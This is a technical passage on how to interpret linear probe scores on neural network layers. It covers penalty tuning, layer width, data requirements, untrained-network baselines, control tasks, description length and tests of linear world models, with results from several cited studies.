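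If a layer has 4,096 features, a linear probe can fit every possible labelling of 1,000 examples in general position, including one decided by coin flips. A training accuracy of 100% is therefore no evidence about the layer. As the number of examples grows, the probe goes from fitting almost any labelling to fitting almost none. This change is very sharp in high dimensions, where *Machine learning with neural networks* (2019) describes it as approaching a step. With 4,096 features, the probe can fit about 98% of labellings of 8,000 examples but only about 1% of labellings of 8,400.

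Real features are often not in general position. *Statistical learning theory of structured data* (2020) notes that if all the points lie in a subspace, the theorem still applies with the dimension of the subspace in place of $d$. *Function-Counting Theory for Low-Dimensional Data Structures* (Häberle and Bölcskei, 2026) extends the count to data made up of several low-dimensional pieces, which may be curved. It proves that most labellings stop being separable once the number of points passes twice the smallest number of dimensions that any piece spans, however many features the vectors have. A layer with 4,096 features can therefore behave like a much narrower one, and two layers of equal width can differ in how easily a probe fits random labels.

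Linear probes on language model features often seem able to fit every training example, even on tasks where held-out accuracy is modest. In *RAPTOR*, Gao, Zhu and colleagues (2026) fitted linear SVMs with almost no penalty to the features of 28 layers on six two-class tasks. The SVM classified every training example correctly in 152 of the 168 cases, including 24 of the 28 layers on Common, a collection of short claims. Yet on held-out claims from Common, a carefully tuned probe averaged at most 74% accuracy across layers for any of the six models tested.

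### What decides the held-out score

Wei, Hu and Steinhardt (2022), in *More Than a Toy*, tested whether theories of ridge regression can predict its held-out error on features from real image networks. The most precise of these theories describes the features by their variance $s_j$ along each principal direction, and the label by the share $t_j$ of its variance that each direction accounts for. Let τ be the share that no linear predictor could recover. For a probe fitted to $n$ examples with penalty λ, the held-out error is then approximately

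$$1 - R^2 \approx \frac{\tau + \sum_j t_j\left(\frac{\kappa}{\kappa+s_j}\right)^2}{1-\frac1n\sum_j\left(\frac{s_j}{s_j+\kappa}\right)^2}, \qquad \kappa = \frac{\lambda}{n} + \frac{\kappa}{n}\sum_j\frac{s_j}{s_j+\kappa}.$$

Here κ is the effective penalty per example. It is larger than λ/n because a small sample restricts a probe much as a penalty does. If there are more features than examples, κ stays above zero even at λ = 0. The probe recovers the part of the label along directions whose variance is well above κ, and misses the part along directions whose variance is well below it. The probe also fits chance patterns in its sample, which makes the denominator less than 1 and raises the error. A stronger penalty moves the denominator closer to 1 but makes the probe miss more of the label.

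Consider two imaginary layers, each with 100 directions of variance 1 and 3,900 directions of variance 0.01. At layer A, half of the label's variance lies along the 100 strong directions and the other half is unpredictable. At layer B, the label is an exact linear function of the features, but it lies entirely along the weak directions. The formula gives these values of R²:

| | Layer A | Layer B |
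|---|---|---|
| Best linear predictor | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| Probe on 1,000 examples, λ = 0 | 0.28 | 0.15 |
| Probe on 1,000 examples, λ = 140 | 0.44 | 0.02 |
| Probe on 3,000 examples, best λ for each layer | 0.48 | 0.74 |

With 1,000 examples, layer A looks more discriminative at either penalty. With 3,000, layer B scores much higher, and it would reach a perfect score at about 4,000. The best penalty also differs between the layers. A penalty of λ = 140 is close to ideal for layer A but makes the label almost undetectable at layer B.

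A single score at one sample size therefore cannot show whether a label is absent from a layer or lies along weak directions. Wei and colleagues point out that noise and signal are interchangeable in high dimensions. In the formula, noise has the same effect as a direction with almost zero variance. Increasing the sample size can distinguish the two cases, because the score keeps rising if the layer contains the signal.

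The same theory helps explain why some features do better than others. Wei and colleagues found that features from pretrained networks gave lower error than features from networks with random weights, even though their variances fell off less favourably, because the labels aligned more with the directions of high variance. With limited data, a good probe score is largely evidence of this alignment.

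For classification, only the threshold and the direction of the weights matter. In the two-cloud setting that Mai and Liao analysed, a penalty makes the direction vary less from sample to sample but tilts its average away from the ideal, towards the difference of the class means. The best penalty strength λ balances these two effects.

### Estimating held-out error from the training examples

The formula is no use for measuring a real layer, because it requires the true variances and the true rule for the label. Variances estimated from a sample can be far off when there are many more features than examples. Wei and colleagues found that an estimate from the 1970s, generalised cross-validation, avoids the problem. It needs only the training error and the effective degrees of freedom:

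$$\text{GCV} = \frac{\text{mean squared training error}}{(1-\mathrm{df}(\lambda)/n)^2}.$$

Generalised cross-validation is the leave-one-out error with each example's leverage replaced by the average leverage. In the four-point example at λ = 2, the mean squared training error is 0.041, the leave-one-out error is 0.081, and the generalised cross-validation error is 0.089.

Wei and colleagues tested the estimate on four sizes of ResNet and five image collections. Their features were mostly derivatives of the network's output with respect to each of its weights, rather than activations, which gives vectors with millions of entries. The estimate was close to the true error over a wide range of sample sizes and penalties, for both pretrained and random networks. Training error was a poor guide to the true error. For example, with a random ResNet-18 and images of clothing, the unpenalised fit's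 training error stayed at zero while its error on new images fell as the sample grew. Error bounds based on the length of the weight vector were misleading here, since they rose as the true error fell.

Generalised cross-validation takes little compute to choose λ for a ridge probe, but it estimates squared error, not accuracy, and like leave-one-out it underestimates error when examples come in groups. The lowest estimate across the λ values tried is also optimistic, so the final score should still come from a separate test set.

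### Why the same λ is not the same penalty

According to Batra and colleagues, ridge penalties make probe scores "comparable across layers and models", but this is true only if λ suits each layer. Rescaling a layer's features changes how strong a given λ is, even though it does not affect how well the best linear predictor can do.

The usual remedy is to standardise every feature to zero mean and unit variance. This removes differences of scale between layers, but correlations between features still make the eigenvalues of $X^\top X$ unequal. Two standardised features with a correlation of 0.9 give eigenvalues of $1.9n$ and $0.1n$, whereas two uncorrelated ones give $n$ for both. The same λ shrinks the weights much more along the $0.1n$ direction than along either direction of the uncorrelated pair.

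Standardising also changes the probe, because it penalises large weights on low-variance features less. In the four-point example, the first feature varies more than the second, and at λ = 2 its weight is 1.67 times as large as the second's. After standardising, with the same λ and the weights converted back to the original units, it is only 0.78 times as large. The degrees of freedom are 1.27 in both cases, so the two probes are equally flexible but weight the features differently. Standardising helps when low-variance features help predict the label and hurts when they are mostly noise. Dividing a whole layer by a single number corrects its scale without changing the relative penalties on its features.

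The meaning of λ varies between programs because some add the penalty to the sum of the losses and others to the average. With 1,000 examples, a λ of 0.01 on the average loss has the same effect as a λ of 10 on the sum. Gao and colleagues use the average, so when they refit a probe on a larger set, they reduce λ to keep the penalty the same relative to the sum.

### Tuning the penalty for every layer

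Gao and colleagues propose RAPTOR, a logistic probe with a ridge penalty and a separate λ for every combination of model, layer and task. They tested it on six language models from the Qwen, Gemma and Llama families, with 3 to 70 billion parameters. The six binary tasks included sentiment, factual statements, hate speech and sarcastic headlines. The probe's input was the vector at the last token of each text.

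The team split each dataset five times into 64% training, 16% validation and 20% test examples. They standardised the features with the training means and variances, tried 100 penalties spanning six orders of magnitude, and kept the one with the highest validation accuracy. They then refitted the probe on the combined training and validation examples and scored it on the test set.

One comparison probe differed only in fixing λ at 1 divided by the number of training examples. That matches the default in scikit-learn, a popular software library, so many researchers would use it without thinking about it. Another probe took the difference of the class means, without standardising, and put the boundary halfway between the means. The table gives test accuracy averaged over all layers and tasks.

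| Model | Tuned λ | Fixed λ | Difference of means |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 78.3% | 74.5% | 71.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 80.4% | 76.5% | 73.4% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 82.5% | 79.0% | 75.2% |
| Gemma-7B | 79.6% | 75.9% | 73.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 83.8% | 80.3% | 76.1% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 86.5% | 83.9% | 78.6% |

Tuning λ raised accuracy by an average of 3.52 percentage points over the fixed penalty and 7.15 points over the difference of means. At the best layer, chosen on validation data, the gains were 3.08 and 3.96 points. The first comparison isolates the effect of λ, while the second also reflects differences in loss, threshold and scaling.

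A constant gain would leave comparisons between models and tasks intact, but the gain from tuning varied a lot. It averaged 6.0 points on Common and only 0.8 on Cities, a set of statements about cities. On HateXplain, the hate speech task, it was enough to reverse the ranking of the three Qwen models:

| HateXplain, average over layers | 3B | 7B | 32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed λ | 68.7% | 67.7% | 66.3% |
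| Tuned λ | 70.9% | 73.0% | 74.0% |

With the default penalty, a researcher would conclude that larger Qwen models represent hate speech less clearly. This is probably because the larger models have wider layers, so the probe overfits more easily under the same weak penalty. The result seems to be the study's best evidence against comparing scores at a fixed λ.

Gao and colleagues also tested xRFM, a more flexible, nonlinear method. Its average over layers was 81.88%, against 81.85% for the tuned linear probe, so the added flexibility made almost no difference overall. However, xRFM did better on Cities, by one to four points depending on the model.

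Stability was measured by refitting each probe 20 times, each time without a random 20% of the examples, and computing the cosine similarity between the resulting weight vectors. Sign was ignored, so 1 means that two vectors lie along the same line. The test covered three models, six tasks and 768 layers. The median of the layer averages was 0.90 for the tuned probe, 0.81 for the fixed penalty, 0.70 for xRFM and 0.99 for the difference of means. The tuned probe was more stable than the fixed one in 15 of the 18 combinations of model and task.

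These similarities are higher than they would be if each refit used a fresh sample, because any two refits share about four fifths of their examples. A method can also be stable without being accurate. The difference of means hardly changed from one refit to the next, but it had the lowest average accuracy of the methods tested.

The train-test split also affected the scores. CounterFact, a set of factual statements, has several statements about each subject. Keeping all statements about a subject on the same side of the split shrank the tuned probe's lead over xRFM at the best layer from 1.94 points to 0.01. Surprisingly, the probe's accuracy rose, from about 84.3% to 85.8%. A random split could cause this difference if true and false statements about a subject come in pairs, because a probe that learns to associate a subject with "true" in training will tend to mislabel the false statement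 about it in the test set.

RAPTOR is a logistic probe, so the exact gains need not carry over to least squares. The reason for tuning applies equally to both.

### Layers of different widths

A wider layer gives a linear probe more weights, and so more ways to fit both the label and the noise. Alain and Bengio kept 1,000 random features from each layer of Inception v3, which gave each probe the same number of weights but a different share of its layer. The share was a quarter for a layer with 4,000 features and 0.23% for one with 426,320. Alain and Bengio write that there was no simple "fair" solution, though 13 of their 17 probes were on layers with more than 100,000 features, which made most of the comparisons less uneven.

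How much the score drops when the probe uses a random subset of features depends on how the layer stores the information. If many features carry roughly the same signal, as neighbouring image positions often do, 1,000 of them may score nearly as well as the full set. If only a handful carry it, the subset will probably miss them. Repeating the probe with several subsets of 500, 1,000 and 2,000 features shows which is the case. If the score is still rising at 2,000, it depends on the size of the subset as well as on the layer.

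Their other suggestions also have drawbacks. Averaging each channel over the image, as they did for ResNet-50, discards the spatial layout and still leaves the later blocks with more features than the early ones. Learning a projection to fewer dimensions can take more storage than the probe. Another option, keeping the same number of principal components at every layer, discards the weak directions, which would remove all the label information from layer B in the earlier example.

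Using all the features is reasonable when measuring what a linear predictor could get from the whole layer. The penalty then has to control overfitting, and a wider layer needs more examples before the score reflects what it contains. Gao and colleagues varied the number of examples at fixed layers and found that a prediction based on the ratio of examples to features tracked the changes in accuracy with a median correlation of 0.90. That figure is somewhat inflated because they picked the penalty that gave the best match in each case. Still, 2,000 examples are a much harder test for a layer with 8,000 features than for one with 1,000.

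### How much data a comparison needs

Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *On the data requirements of probing*, tried to turn this into a rule. They start from a standard bound from learning theory. For accuracy, if a probe can take $|\mathcal{F}|$ different settings, then with probability at least $1-\delta$ its accuracy is within

$$\sqrt{\frac{2\ln(2|\mathcal{F}|/\delta)}{n}}$$

of the best possible in its family. For a layer with 4,096 features and δ = 10⁻⁸, they conclude that 40,000 training examples guarantee a margin of 0.05.

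That number is wrong because it is based on a count of $2^{32} \times 4{,}097$ settings for 4,097 weights stored as 32-bit numbers. Each weight can take any of its $2^{32}$ values independently of the others, so there are $(2^{32})^{4097}$ settings. With the correct count, the same bound requires about 73 million examples. The bound is a worst-case guarantee that ignores the penalty and the structure of the features, and it is far too pessimistic for planning an experiment.

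Their experiments do not depend on the bound and are more useful. They asked how many test examples it takes to detect a difference between two probes with a probability of at least 0.8, using McNemar's test. This test looks only at examples that exactly one of the probes gets right. If probe A alone is right on $a$ examples and probe B alone on $b$, the test statistic is

$$\chi^2 = \frac{(a-b)^2}{a+b},$$

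and a value above 3.84 is significant at the 5% level. Suppose A is two points more accurate than B on 1,000 examples. If $a = 60$ and $b = 40$, the statistic is 4.0, which is just significant. If $a = 150$ and $b = 130$, it is 1.4, which is not. The same gap in accuracy can be convincing or not, depending on how often the probes disagree.

Zhu and colleagues compared BERT with a copy damaged by brief training on scrambled text. The two models' accuracies differed by roughly 9 to 15 points on a task about swapped words, and 256 test examples were enough to tell them apart. Distinguishing BERT from GloVe, which gives each word a fixed vector, took 4,096 test examples on a task about verb tense, and 1,024 were too few. Even about 16,400 were not enough to distinguish a logistic probe from a small neural network on the swapped-words task. Zhu and colleagues regard such a comparison as having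 collapsed, since there may be no difference to find, however much data is collected.

They recommend estimating the difference with a pilot study before collecting the full dataset. This is sensible, but the estimate is very unstable when the difference is small. For BERT and GloVe, the recommended training set ranged from about 158,000 to 4.6 million examples depending on the pilot, and the error in the bound also affects both figures.

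### A protocol for a comparable score

The following procedure removes most of the avoidable differences between layers.

1. Split the examples into training, validation and test sets, and use the same split at every layer. Keep related examples, such as those from one speaker or about one subject, on the same side.
2. Decide how to handle unequal widths before looking at any scores. Either use all the features or the same number at every layer, and in the second case repeat the probe with several random subsets.
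3. Centre and rescale the features with training statistics only, in the same way at every layer.
4. Choose λ separately for each layer and label on the validation set, from a grid that spans several orders of magnitude. If the best value is at the end of the grid, extend the grid. For a ridge probe, one decomposition per layer covers every λ and every label.
5. Refit on the training and validation examples together, adjusting λ if the program averages the loss, and score the probe once on the test set. Report the numbers of examples and features and the effective degrees of freedom next to the score.
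6. Use McNemar's test on the shared test examples to compare two layers, and repeat the whole procedure with several splits. If the aim is to report the best layer, pick it on the validation set, because the highest of 30 test scores is partly luck.
7. Refit with a quarter and a half of the training examples, tuning λ again each time. If the score has levelled off, it is probably close to the best linear score. If it is still rising, it is only a lower estimate.

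The last step is most worth doing when two layers have similar scores. If their curves cross as the sample grows, as they do for layers A and B, one layer is better for learning from few labels and the other contains more information that a linear predictor could use with more labels.

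## Whether the score reflects learning: untrained networks and control tasks

A tuned probe with enough data gives a good estimate of how well a linear predictor can perform using a layer's features. The estimate would be just as accurate for a network with random weights, so a high score alone doesn't show that the features were learned. To check, one can fit the same probe to an untrained copy of the network and compare the scores.

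### Untrained baselines

Alain and Bengio ran this check on a small classifier of handwritten digits, with a probe before and after every operation. In the untrained network, the probes' test error fell from 8% to 2% across the layers. The biggest drop came at the first ReLU, an operation that replaces negative numbers with zero. In the trained network, the error fell at nearly every operation. A score that improves with depth is weak evidence of learning, because random layers can produce the same pattern.

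Random networks do well on other data too. Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, cite surprisingly strong results for random encoders of words and sentences, the latter from Wieting and Kiela. Lu, Lu and Moses (2021), in *Random Embeddings and Linear Regression Can Predict Protein Function*, tested three protein embedders, networks that turn a chain of amino acids into a vector. The largest had taken 23.5 days to train on 1,024 processors. They used linear regression on the vectors to predict measurable properties, such as how brightly a protein glows. Untrained copies could perform about as well as the pretrained embedders. On two groups of fluorescence tests, a plain list of the amino acid at each position beat all three pretrained embedders.

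Longer random vectors also gave better predictions. When Lu and colleagues increased the output of a generic random network from 2 to 2,048 numbers, the rank correlation between predicted and true values rose from −0.02 to 0.58 for one family of light-sensitive proteins. Architecture also mattered. The best untrained embedder, which slides small filters along the protein chain, did almost as well as its pretrained version. The generic network did worst, even with 1,024 outputs.

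Elsewhere, untrained networks score far below trained ones. In *Probing via Prompting*, Li, Cotterell and Sachan (2022) fitted logistic probes to the last layer of GPT-2, an early language model, and to the last layer of a copy with random weights.

| Task | Always guessing the commonest label | Untrained GPT-2 | Pretrained GPT-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech | 12.6% | 38.8% | 89.6% |
| Type of phrase | 35.7% | 42.7% | 71.3% |
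| Type of named entity | 15.9% | 29.8% | 87.8% |
| Semantic role (who did what to whom) | 33.4% | 48.0% | 77.4% |
| Whether two phrases refer to the same thing | 78.3% | 78.3% | 81.2% |

The last row shows the smallest gain of the five, because the probe beats a constant guess by only three points. Without the baselines, its 81.2% would look better than the 71.3% for phrase types.

The comparison between trained and untrained networks has to use held-out examples. In *Foundation Model's Embedded Representations May Detect Distribution Shift*, Vargas, Tsou and colleagues (2023) fitted linear probes to 300 tweets to classify their sentiment as positive or negative. On those tweets, the probe on untrained GPT-2 reached 85.7%, about ten points behind the probe on the pretrained model. On 59 new tweets, it reached 57.8%, while the probe on the pretrained model reached 86.3%.

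The baseline score also depends on which weights a researcher randomises. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) probed ELMo for parts of speech. Their baseline was a random network given ELMo's trained word vectors as input. A linear probe scored 96.3% on this baseline, 97.2% on ELMo's first layer and 96.6% on its second. Comparing ELMo with this baseline isolates what training added to the layers that combine words in context. Randomising all of GPT-2, as Li and colleagues did, also removes what the model had learned about individual words, which probably explains much of the difference between the two baseline scores, 96.3% and 38.8%. Li and colleagues also trained their probes for only one pass through the data, which may have left the probe on the random features further from its optimum.

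The untrained network needs its own penalty strength. Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt (2026), in *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?*, fitted ridge probes to DINOv3-B/16, a pretrained image network, to predict the positions of four people and two animals in computer-drawn scenes. With the penalty λ fixed at 1, the average R² was 0.88 for the pretrained network and 0.33 for an untrained one. With λ chosen by cross-validation, the scores were 0.91 and 0.66. The untrained features had 14 to 29 times less total variance, so the fixed penalty was much stronger for them and more than doubled the apparent gain from training.

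A probe on the raw input is another useful baseline. On the same scenes, a ridge probe on the pixels of images shrunk to 32 × 32 scored 0.995. The comparison is uneven because the pixel probe had 3,072 numbers per image, while the probe on the network had 768. Still, positions were already linearly decodable from the input, so it is hard to credit training with making them decodable.

### Why random layers make labels decodable

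The XOR problem, where no linear probe gets an R² above zero, shows how little it can take. Add one neuron with random weights $w_1$ and $w_2$ that squares its weighted sum. Both features are −1 or 1, so $x_1^2 = x_2^2 = 1$ and the neuron's output is

$$(w_1x_1 + w_2x_2)^2 = w_1^2 + w_2^2 + 2w_1w_2\,x_1x_2.$$

With the weights 1.5 and −0.5, the output is 1 for both "same" points and 4 for both "different" points. A linear probe on this one feature has an R² of 1, even though nothing in the network was fitted to the labels. Almost any other weights would give the same R².

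Xu, Yaras and colleagues (2026), in *Linearly Separable Features in Shallow Nonlinear Networks*, prove a general version. Suppose each of two classes fills its own $r$-dimensional subspace through the origin, and the subspaces meet only there. In XOR, these are the two diagonal lines. A layer of random squaring neurons then makes the classes linearly separable with probability at least $1-\delta$ if its width is at least of the order

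$$\frac{r^3}{\sin^2\theta}\,\log\frac{r}{\delta},$$

where θ is the smallest angle between the subspaces. The number of pixels does not appear in the formula, and neither does the number of examples. Earlier results for classes of arbitrary shape needed widths that grow exponentially.

The proof constructs the separating weights. On average, a neuron responds more strongly to inputs from the subspace that its random weights lie closer to. The proof therefore gives each neuron a readout weight of +1 if it is closer to the first subspace and −1 if it is closer to the second. This pushes the two classes' scores apart, and with enough neurons the exceptions average out.

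Real photographs only roughly match this description. With 10,000 images from each of two collections, a linear classifier on about 2,000 to 4,000 random features fitted its training images almost perfectly, but this is weak evidence because the classifier has so many weights. On synthetic data that lie exactly on subspaces, accuracy on new examples also reached 100%.

For numerical labels the explanation is simpler still. Let $\psi_\omega(x)$ be the output of a neuron with random weights ω, and suppose the label is an average over all such neurons with suitable coefficients, $z(x) = \mathbb{E}_\omega[\beta(\omega)\,\psi_\omega(x)]$. A layer with $d$ random neurons contains a sample of $d$ terms from that average, so a probe with the weights $\beta(\omega_i)/d$ computes the sample mean. If no neuron's output exceeds $K$ in size and the mean of $\beta^2$ is at most $R^2$, the expected squared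 error is at most

$$\frac{K^2R^2}{d}.$$

With $K = 1$ and $R^2 = 10$, the bound is 0.1 for 100 neurons and 0.01 for 1,000. Labels that change abruptly with the input need a larger $R$ and therefore a wider layer. This bound also covers new inputs, whereas Cover's theorem is about fitting arbitrary labels on a fixed set of points. The bound guarantees that good weights exist, but the probe still needs enough examples to find them.

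### Control tasks

A probe can score well because its labels are easy to memorise. Many English words nearly always have the same part of speech, so a probe that can recognise words needs only to remember a tag for each. Voita and Titov trained a small neural network to predict these tags from ELMo's word vectors, which ignore context, and it got 93.7% of them right.

Hewitt and Liang designed control tasks to measure how much a probe can achieve this way. For each distinct word in the vocabulary, they drew one of 45 tags at random, with the same frequencies as in the real data, and gave that tag to every occurrence of the word. If "dog" draws "adverb", it is an adverb in every sentence. The probe, inputs and set of possible answers stay the same. Since the tags have no pattern, the probe can only succeed by identifying words and memorising their tags. It can still score well on new sentences,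 because most words in them also occur in training. Selectivity is the difference between the two scores:

$$\text{selectivity} = \text{accuracy on the real task} - \text{accuracy on the control task}.$$

On ELMo's first layer, the results were:

| Probe | Parts of speech | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Linear, weights restricted to rank 10 | 97.0% | 64.0% | 33.0 |
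| One hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer of 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The large nonlinear probe beat the linear one by 0.1 points on real tags and by 21.6 points on random ones. This is a good argument for linear probes, although they also memorised many of the random tags. A suitable penalty on the weights could also raise selectivity with little loss of accuracy. Dropout, which randomly switches off features during training and was the usual remedy at the time, did not do so reliably.

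Hewitt and Liang then compared layers using the ordinary linear probe.

| Features | Parts of speech | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random network on trained word vectors | 96.3% | 75.7% | 20.6 |
| ELMo, first layer | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| ELMo, second layer | 96.6% | 65.2% | 31.4 |

The second layer's probe accuracy is lower than the first's and barely higher than the random network's, but its selectivity is the highest of the three. Hewitt and Liang suggest that word identity is harder to read from the second layer, so a probe there has to rely more on other information that correlates with part of speech.

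The main objection to selectivity is that control accuracy depends on the layer as well as on the probe. Li and colleagues tested this by running a control task on pretrained and untrained versions of GPT-2. If control accuracy reflected only the probe's ability to memorise, it would be the same for both. A logistic probe scored 48.8% on the pretrained model and 35.8% on the untrained one, and a probe with hidden layers scored 69.6% and 45.7%.

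The two kinds of check can lead to opposite conclusions. Li and colleagues also tried prompting, in which they trained a short series of vectors to put before the text and had GPT-2 produce the label. With the untrained model, prompting got only 13.1% of the parts of speech right, so by that standard it learned the least by itself of the three methods. But with the pretrained model, it scored 74.5% on the control task, which made it the least selective of the three.

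A layer that discards word identity and leaves everything else alone gains selectivity without representing grammar any better. Barez and colleagues therefore go too far when they write that high selectivity indicates that a representation "genuinely encodes the target property". Selectivity can also be negative. It was −4.3 for a nearly linear probe that used the random network's features to predict which word each word depends on grammatically, because the control task was easier than the real one. Selectivity is safest for choosing between probes on the same layer.

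Belinkov points out that control tasks suit properties of words and are harder to construct for whole sentences, which rarely recur. A common substitute is to shuffle the labels among all examples. *Do Language Models Know the Way to Rome?* (2021) does this ten times for geographical targets and reports how much lower the real probe's error is, as a fraction of the error with shuffled labels. Shuffling is a weaker check than a control task because no probe can predict shuffled labels on new examples, however well it memorises. For squared error, the reported fraction is therefore close to an ordinary R².

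Shuffling labels within groups is more informative. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses probes to predict which hidden states from a language model's written reasoning will lead to success when patched into the model. States from early in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could do well just by detecting position. One control shuffles the labels among states at the same position, which preserves the link between position and success but removes any other link between the states and the labels. The real probes beat this control in all 50 cases, by an average of 0.284 for one model and 0.263 for another, on a scale where chance is 0.5 and perfect ranking is 1. The same design would work for any known nuisance variable, such as the speaker in a speech recording.

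### Description length

Voita and Titov propose measuring how much effort a probe needs to reach its accuracy. In their setup, Alice and Bob both have the features of $n$ examples, but only Alice has the labels, which she wants to send to Bob in as few bits as possible. If the features and labels are related in a simple way, a probe can learn the relation from a few examples and compress the remaining labels.

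They call the easier of their two methods online coding. It works as follows:

1. Alice and Bob agree on a type of probe, a training procedure and a series of block boundaries $t_1 < t_2 < \dots < t_S = n$.
2. Alice sends the first $t_1$ labels without compression. With $K$ classes, each costs $\log_2 K$ bits.
3. Both fit the same probe to those labels. Alice uses its predicted probabilities to encode the next block, which costs $-\log_2 p$ bits for a label that the probe gave probability $p$.
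4. Both refit the probe on everything sent so far, and they repeat the last step until Bob has every label.

The total is

$$L = t_1\log_2 K - \sum_{i=1}^{S-1}\log_2 p_i\big(y_{t_i+1},\dots,y_{t_{i+1}} \mid h_{t_i+1},\dots,h_{t_{i+1}}\big),$$

where $p_i$ is the probe fitted to the first $t_i$ examples. Bob never needs to receive the probe's weights, because he can compute them himself.

Suppose there are 1,000 labels in two classes, and probes on two layers end up equally good, but one takes longer to get there.

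| Labels sent | Quick layer | Slow layer |
|---|---|---|
| First 100, uncompressed | 100 bits | 100 bits |
| Next 400, probe fitted to 100 | 400 × 0.2 = 80 bits | 400 × 0.8 = 320 bits |
| Last 500, probe fitted to 500 | 500 × 0.1 = 50 bits | 500 × 0.1 = 50 bits |
| Total | 230 bits | 470 bits |

Usable information would rate the layers equally if their probes' losses stayed equal with unlimited data. Description length also reflects how much data each probe needs to reach a low loss, which is measured by refitting the probe on growing portions of the data. A ridge probe would suit this refitting because a researcher can add each new portion to $X^\top X$, but the researcher would first have to convert the probe's scores into probabilities.

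Voita and Titov applied the method to ELMo using the least selective kind of probe, which has two hidden layers of 1,000 units. Each cell lists the result for real parts of speech first and the result for the control task second.

| Layer | Accuracy, real / control | Online code in kilobits, real / control |
|---|---|---|
| Word vectors | 93.7% / 96.3% | 173 / 302 |
| First | 97.5% / 91.9% | 96 / 515 |
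| Second | 97.3% / 89.4% | 115 / 717 |

On the word vectors, accuracy is higher for random tags than for real ones, but the random tags take 75% more bits to encode. Across ten probe settings at this layer, accuracy put the tasks in the wrong order eight times, while description length never did. Description length was also more stable when only the random seed changed. The first layer had higher accuracy than the second with one seed (97.48% against 97.31%) and lower accuracy with another (97.38% against 97.48%), while the code lengths kept the same order. A second method, which encodes the probe's weights explicitly, gave results consistent with online coding. A ridge probe solved in closed form has no seed to vary, so description length loses part of this advantage there.

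Voita and Titov also compared ELMo with a version that had random weights above the word vectors.

| Task, first layer | Accuracy, trained / random | Errors, random ÷ trained | Online code in kilobits, trained / random | Code, random ÷ trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech | 97.8% / 95.7% | 1.95 | 192 / 294 | 1.53 |
| Type of phrase | 86.4% / 77.6% | 1.65 | 570 / 1,081 | 1.90 |
| Semantic role | 91.9% / 84.4% | 1.93 | 212 / 365 | 1.72 |
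| Type of named entity | 95.0% / 93.5% | 1.30 | 27 / 35 | 1.30 |

They conclude that description length shows a large difference where accuracy does not, but the ratios suggest otherwise. Accuracies of 97.8% and 95.7% look close, but the probe makes nearly twice as many errors on the random network as on the trained one, and the ratio between the code lengths is smaller than that. Error rates would therefore work about as well as description length for telling trained networks from random ones. The case for description length is stronger on control tasks, where accuracy gives the wrong order.

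### Three tests of a linear representation

A probe can also succeed on a trained network for the same reason that it succeeds on a random one: the layer is rich enough to contain a linear readout of almost anything. Kutluozen and colleagues set out to distinguish this from a layer that is organised around the label. They work with numerical properties of the scene, called factors, such as an object's position. Let $z$ contain the factors, rescaled to be uncorrelated with unit variance. A network is a *linear world model* of the factors, with residual level $\sigma^2$, if its features satisfy

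$$h = Az + \mu + \varepsilon, \qquad \mathbb{E}[\varepsilon z^\top] = 0, \qquad \mathbb{E}\|\varepsilon\|^2 \le \sigma^2\|A\|^2.$$

Here μ is a constant vector and ε is what a linear function of the factors does not explain. Since $\|A\|^2$ is the variance the factors explain, a small $\sigma^2$ means that they explain most of the layer's variance. An ordinary probe can score well even when the factors explain little of it. For example, if a layer had two features equal to two factors and 998 unrelated features of the same variance, a probe would recover the factors perfectly, though they make up 0.2% of the variance.

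Kutluozen and colleagues propose three tests:

- **Reverse predictivity** turns the regression round and predicts the features from the factors. The resulting reverse R² is the share of the features' total variance that is linear in the factors, 0.002 in the example. With $r$ independent factors it cannot exceed the share of variance in the top $r$ principal components, so they also report it as a fraction of this ceiling.
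- **Spectral concentration** takes the top $r$ principal components, gives each the same variance, and measures how much of it is linear in the factors. It is high if the layer's leading directions are the factors.
- **Transfer** fits the probe under one condition and scores it under another, such as a different drawing style.

They first tried the tests in a simulation where 256 fixed random cosine functions scrambled two factors before a small ReLU network received them. In untrained networks, the forward R² (the ordinary probe score) approached 1 by a width of about 100, while the reverse R² levelled off near 0.2. They also trained networks to report the factors through a linear readout. At a width of 1,024, the forward R² was 1.000 with or without a penalty on the weights, but the reverse R² was 0.9935 with the penalty and 0.7841 without it. Reading a factor from a direction with little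 variance takes large readout weights, so the penalty pushes the network to give the factors more variance. With the penalty, two directions held 99.6% of the features' variance, compared with 25% in an untrained network.

Of the three tests, only reverse predictivity separated trained from untrained networks at every width. Untrained networks scored 0.71 on spectral concentration at a width of 1,024, and their transfer scores approached those of trained networks in wide layers.

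Kutluozen and colleagues then tested six pretrained vision transformers on their drawn scenes, using the 12 coordinates of the people and animals as factors. They drew each scene twice, once as an underwater world and once as a western. The table gives results for the pretrained network first and an untrained copy second. Transfer is the correlation between predicted and true positions in the other style.

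| Network (features) | Forward R² | Reverse R² | Fraction of ceiling | Spectral concentration | Transfer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv3-S (384) | 0.86 / 0.45 | 0.257 / 0.023 | 0.38 / 0.04 | 0.27 / 0.03 | 0.47 / 0.09 |
| DINOv3-B (768) | 0.91 / 0.66 | 0.188 / 0.023 | 0.31 / 0.04 | 0.26 / 0.03 | 0.46 / 0.10 |
| DINOv3-L (1,024) | 0.91 / 0.74 | 0.169 / 0.024 | 0.26 / 0.05 | 0.24 / 0.02 | 0.48 / 0.06 |
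| DINOv2-B (768) | 0.91 / 0.58 | 0.224 / 0.028 | 0.35 / 0.05 | 0.26 / 0.04 | 0.34 / 0.07 |
| DeiT-B (768) | 0.89 / 0.55 | 0.186 / 0.020 | 0.27 / 0.04 | 0.23 / 0.02 | 0.26 / 0.02 |
| CLIP-B (768) | 0.87 / 0.45 | 0.174 / 0.020 | 0.27 / 0.04 | 0.21 / 0.02 | 0.34 / 0.31 |

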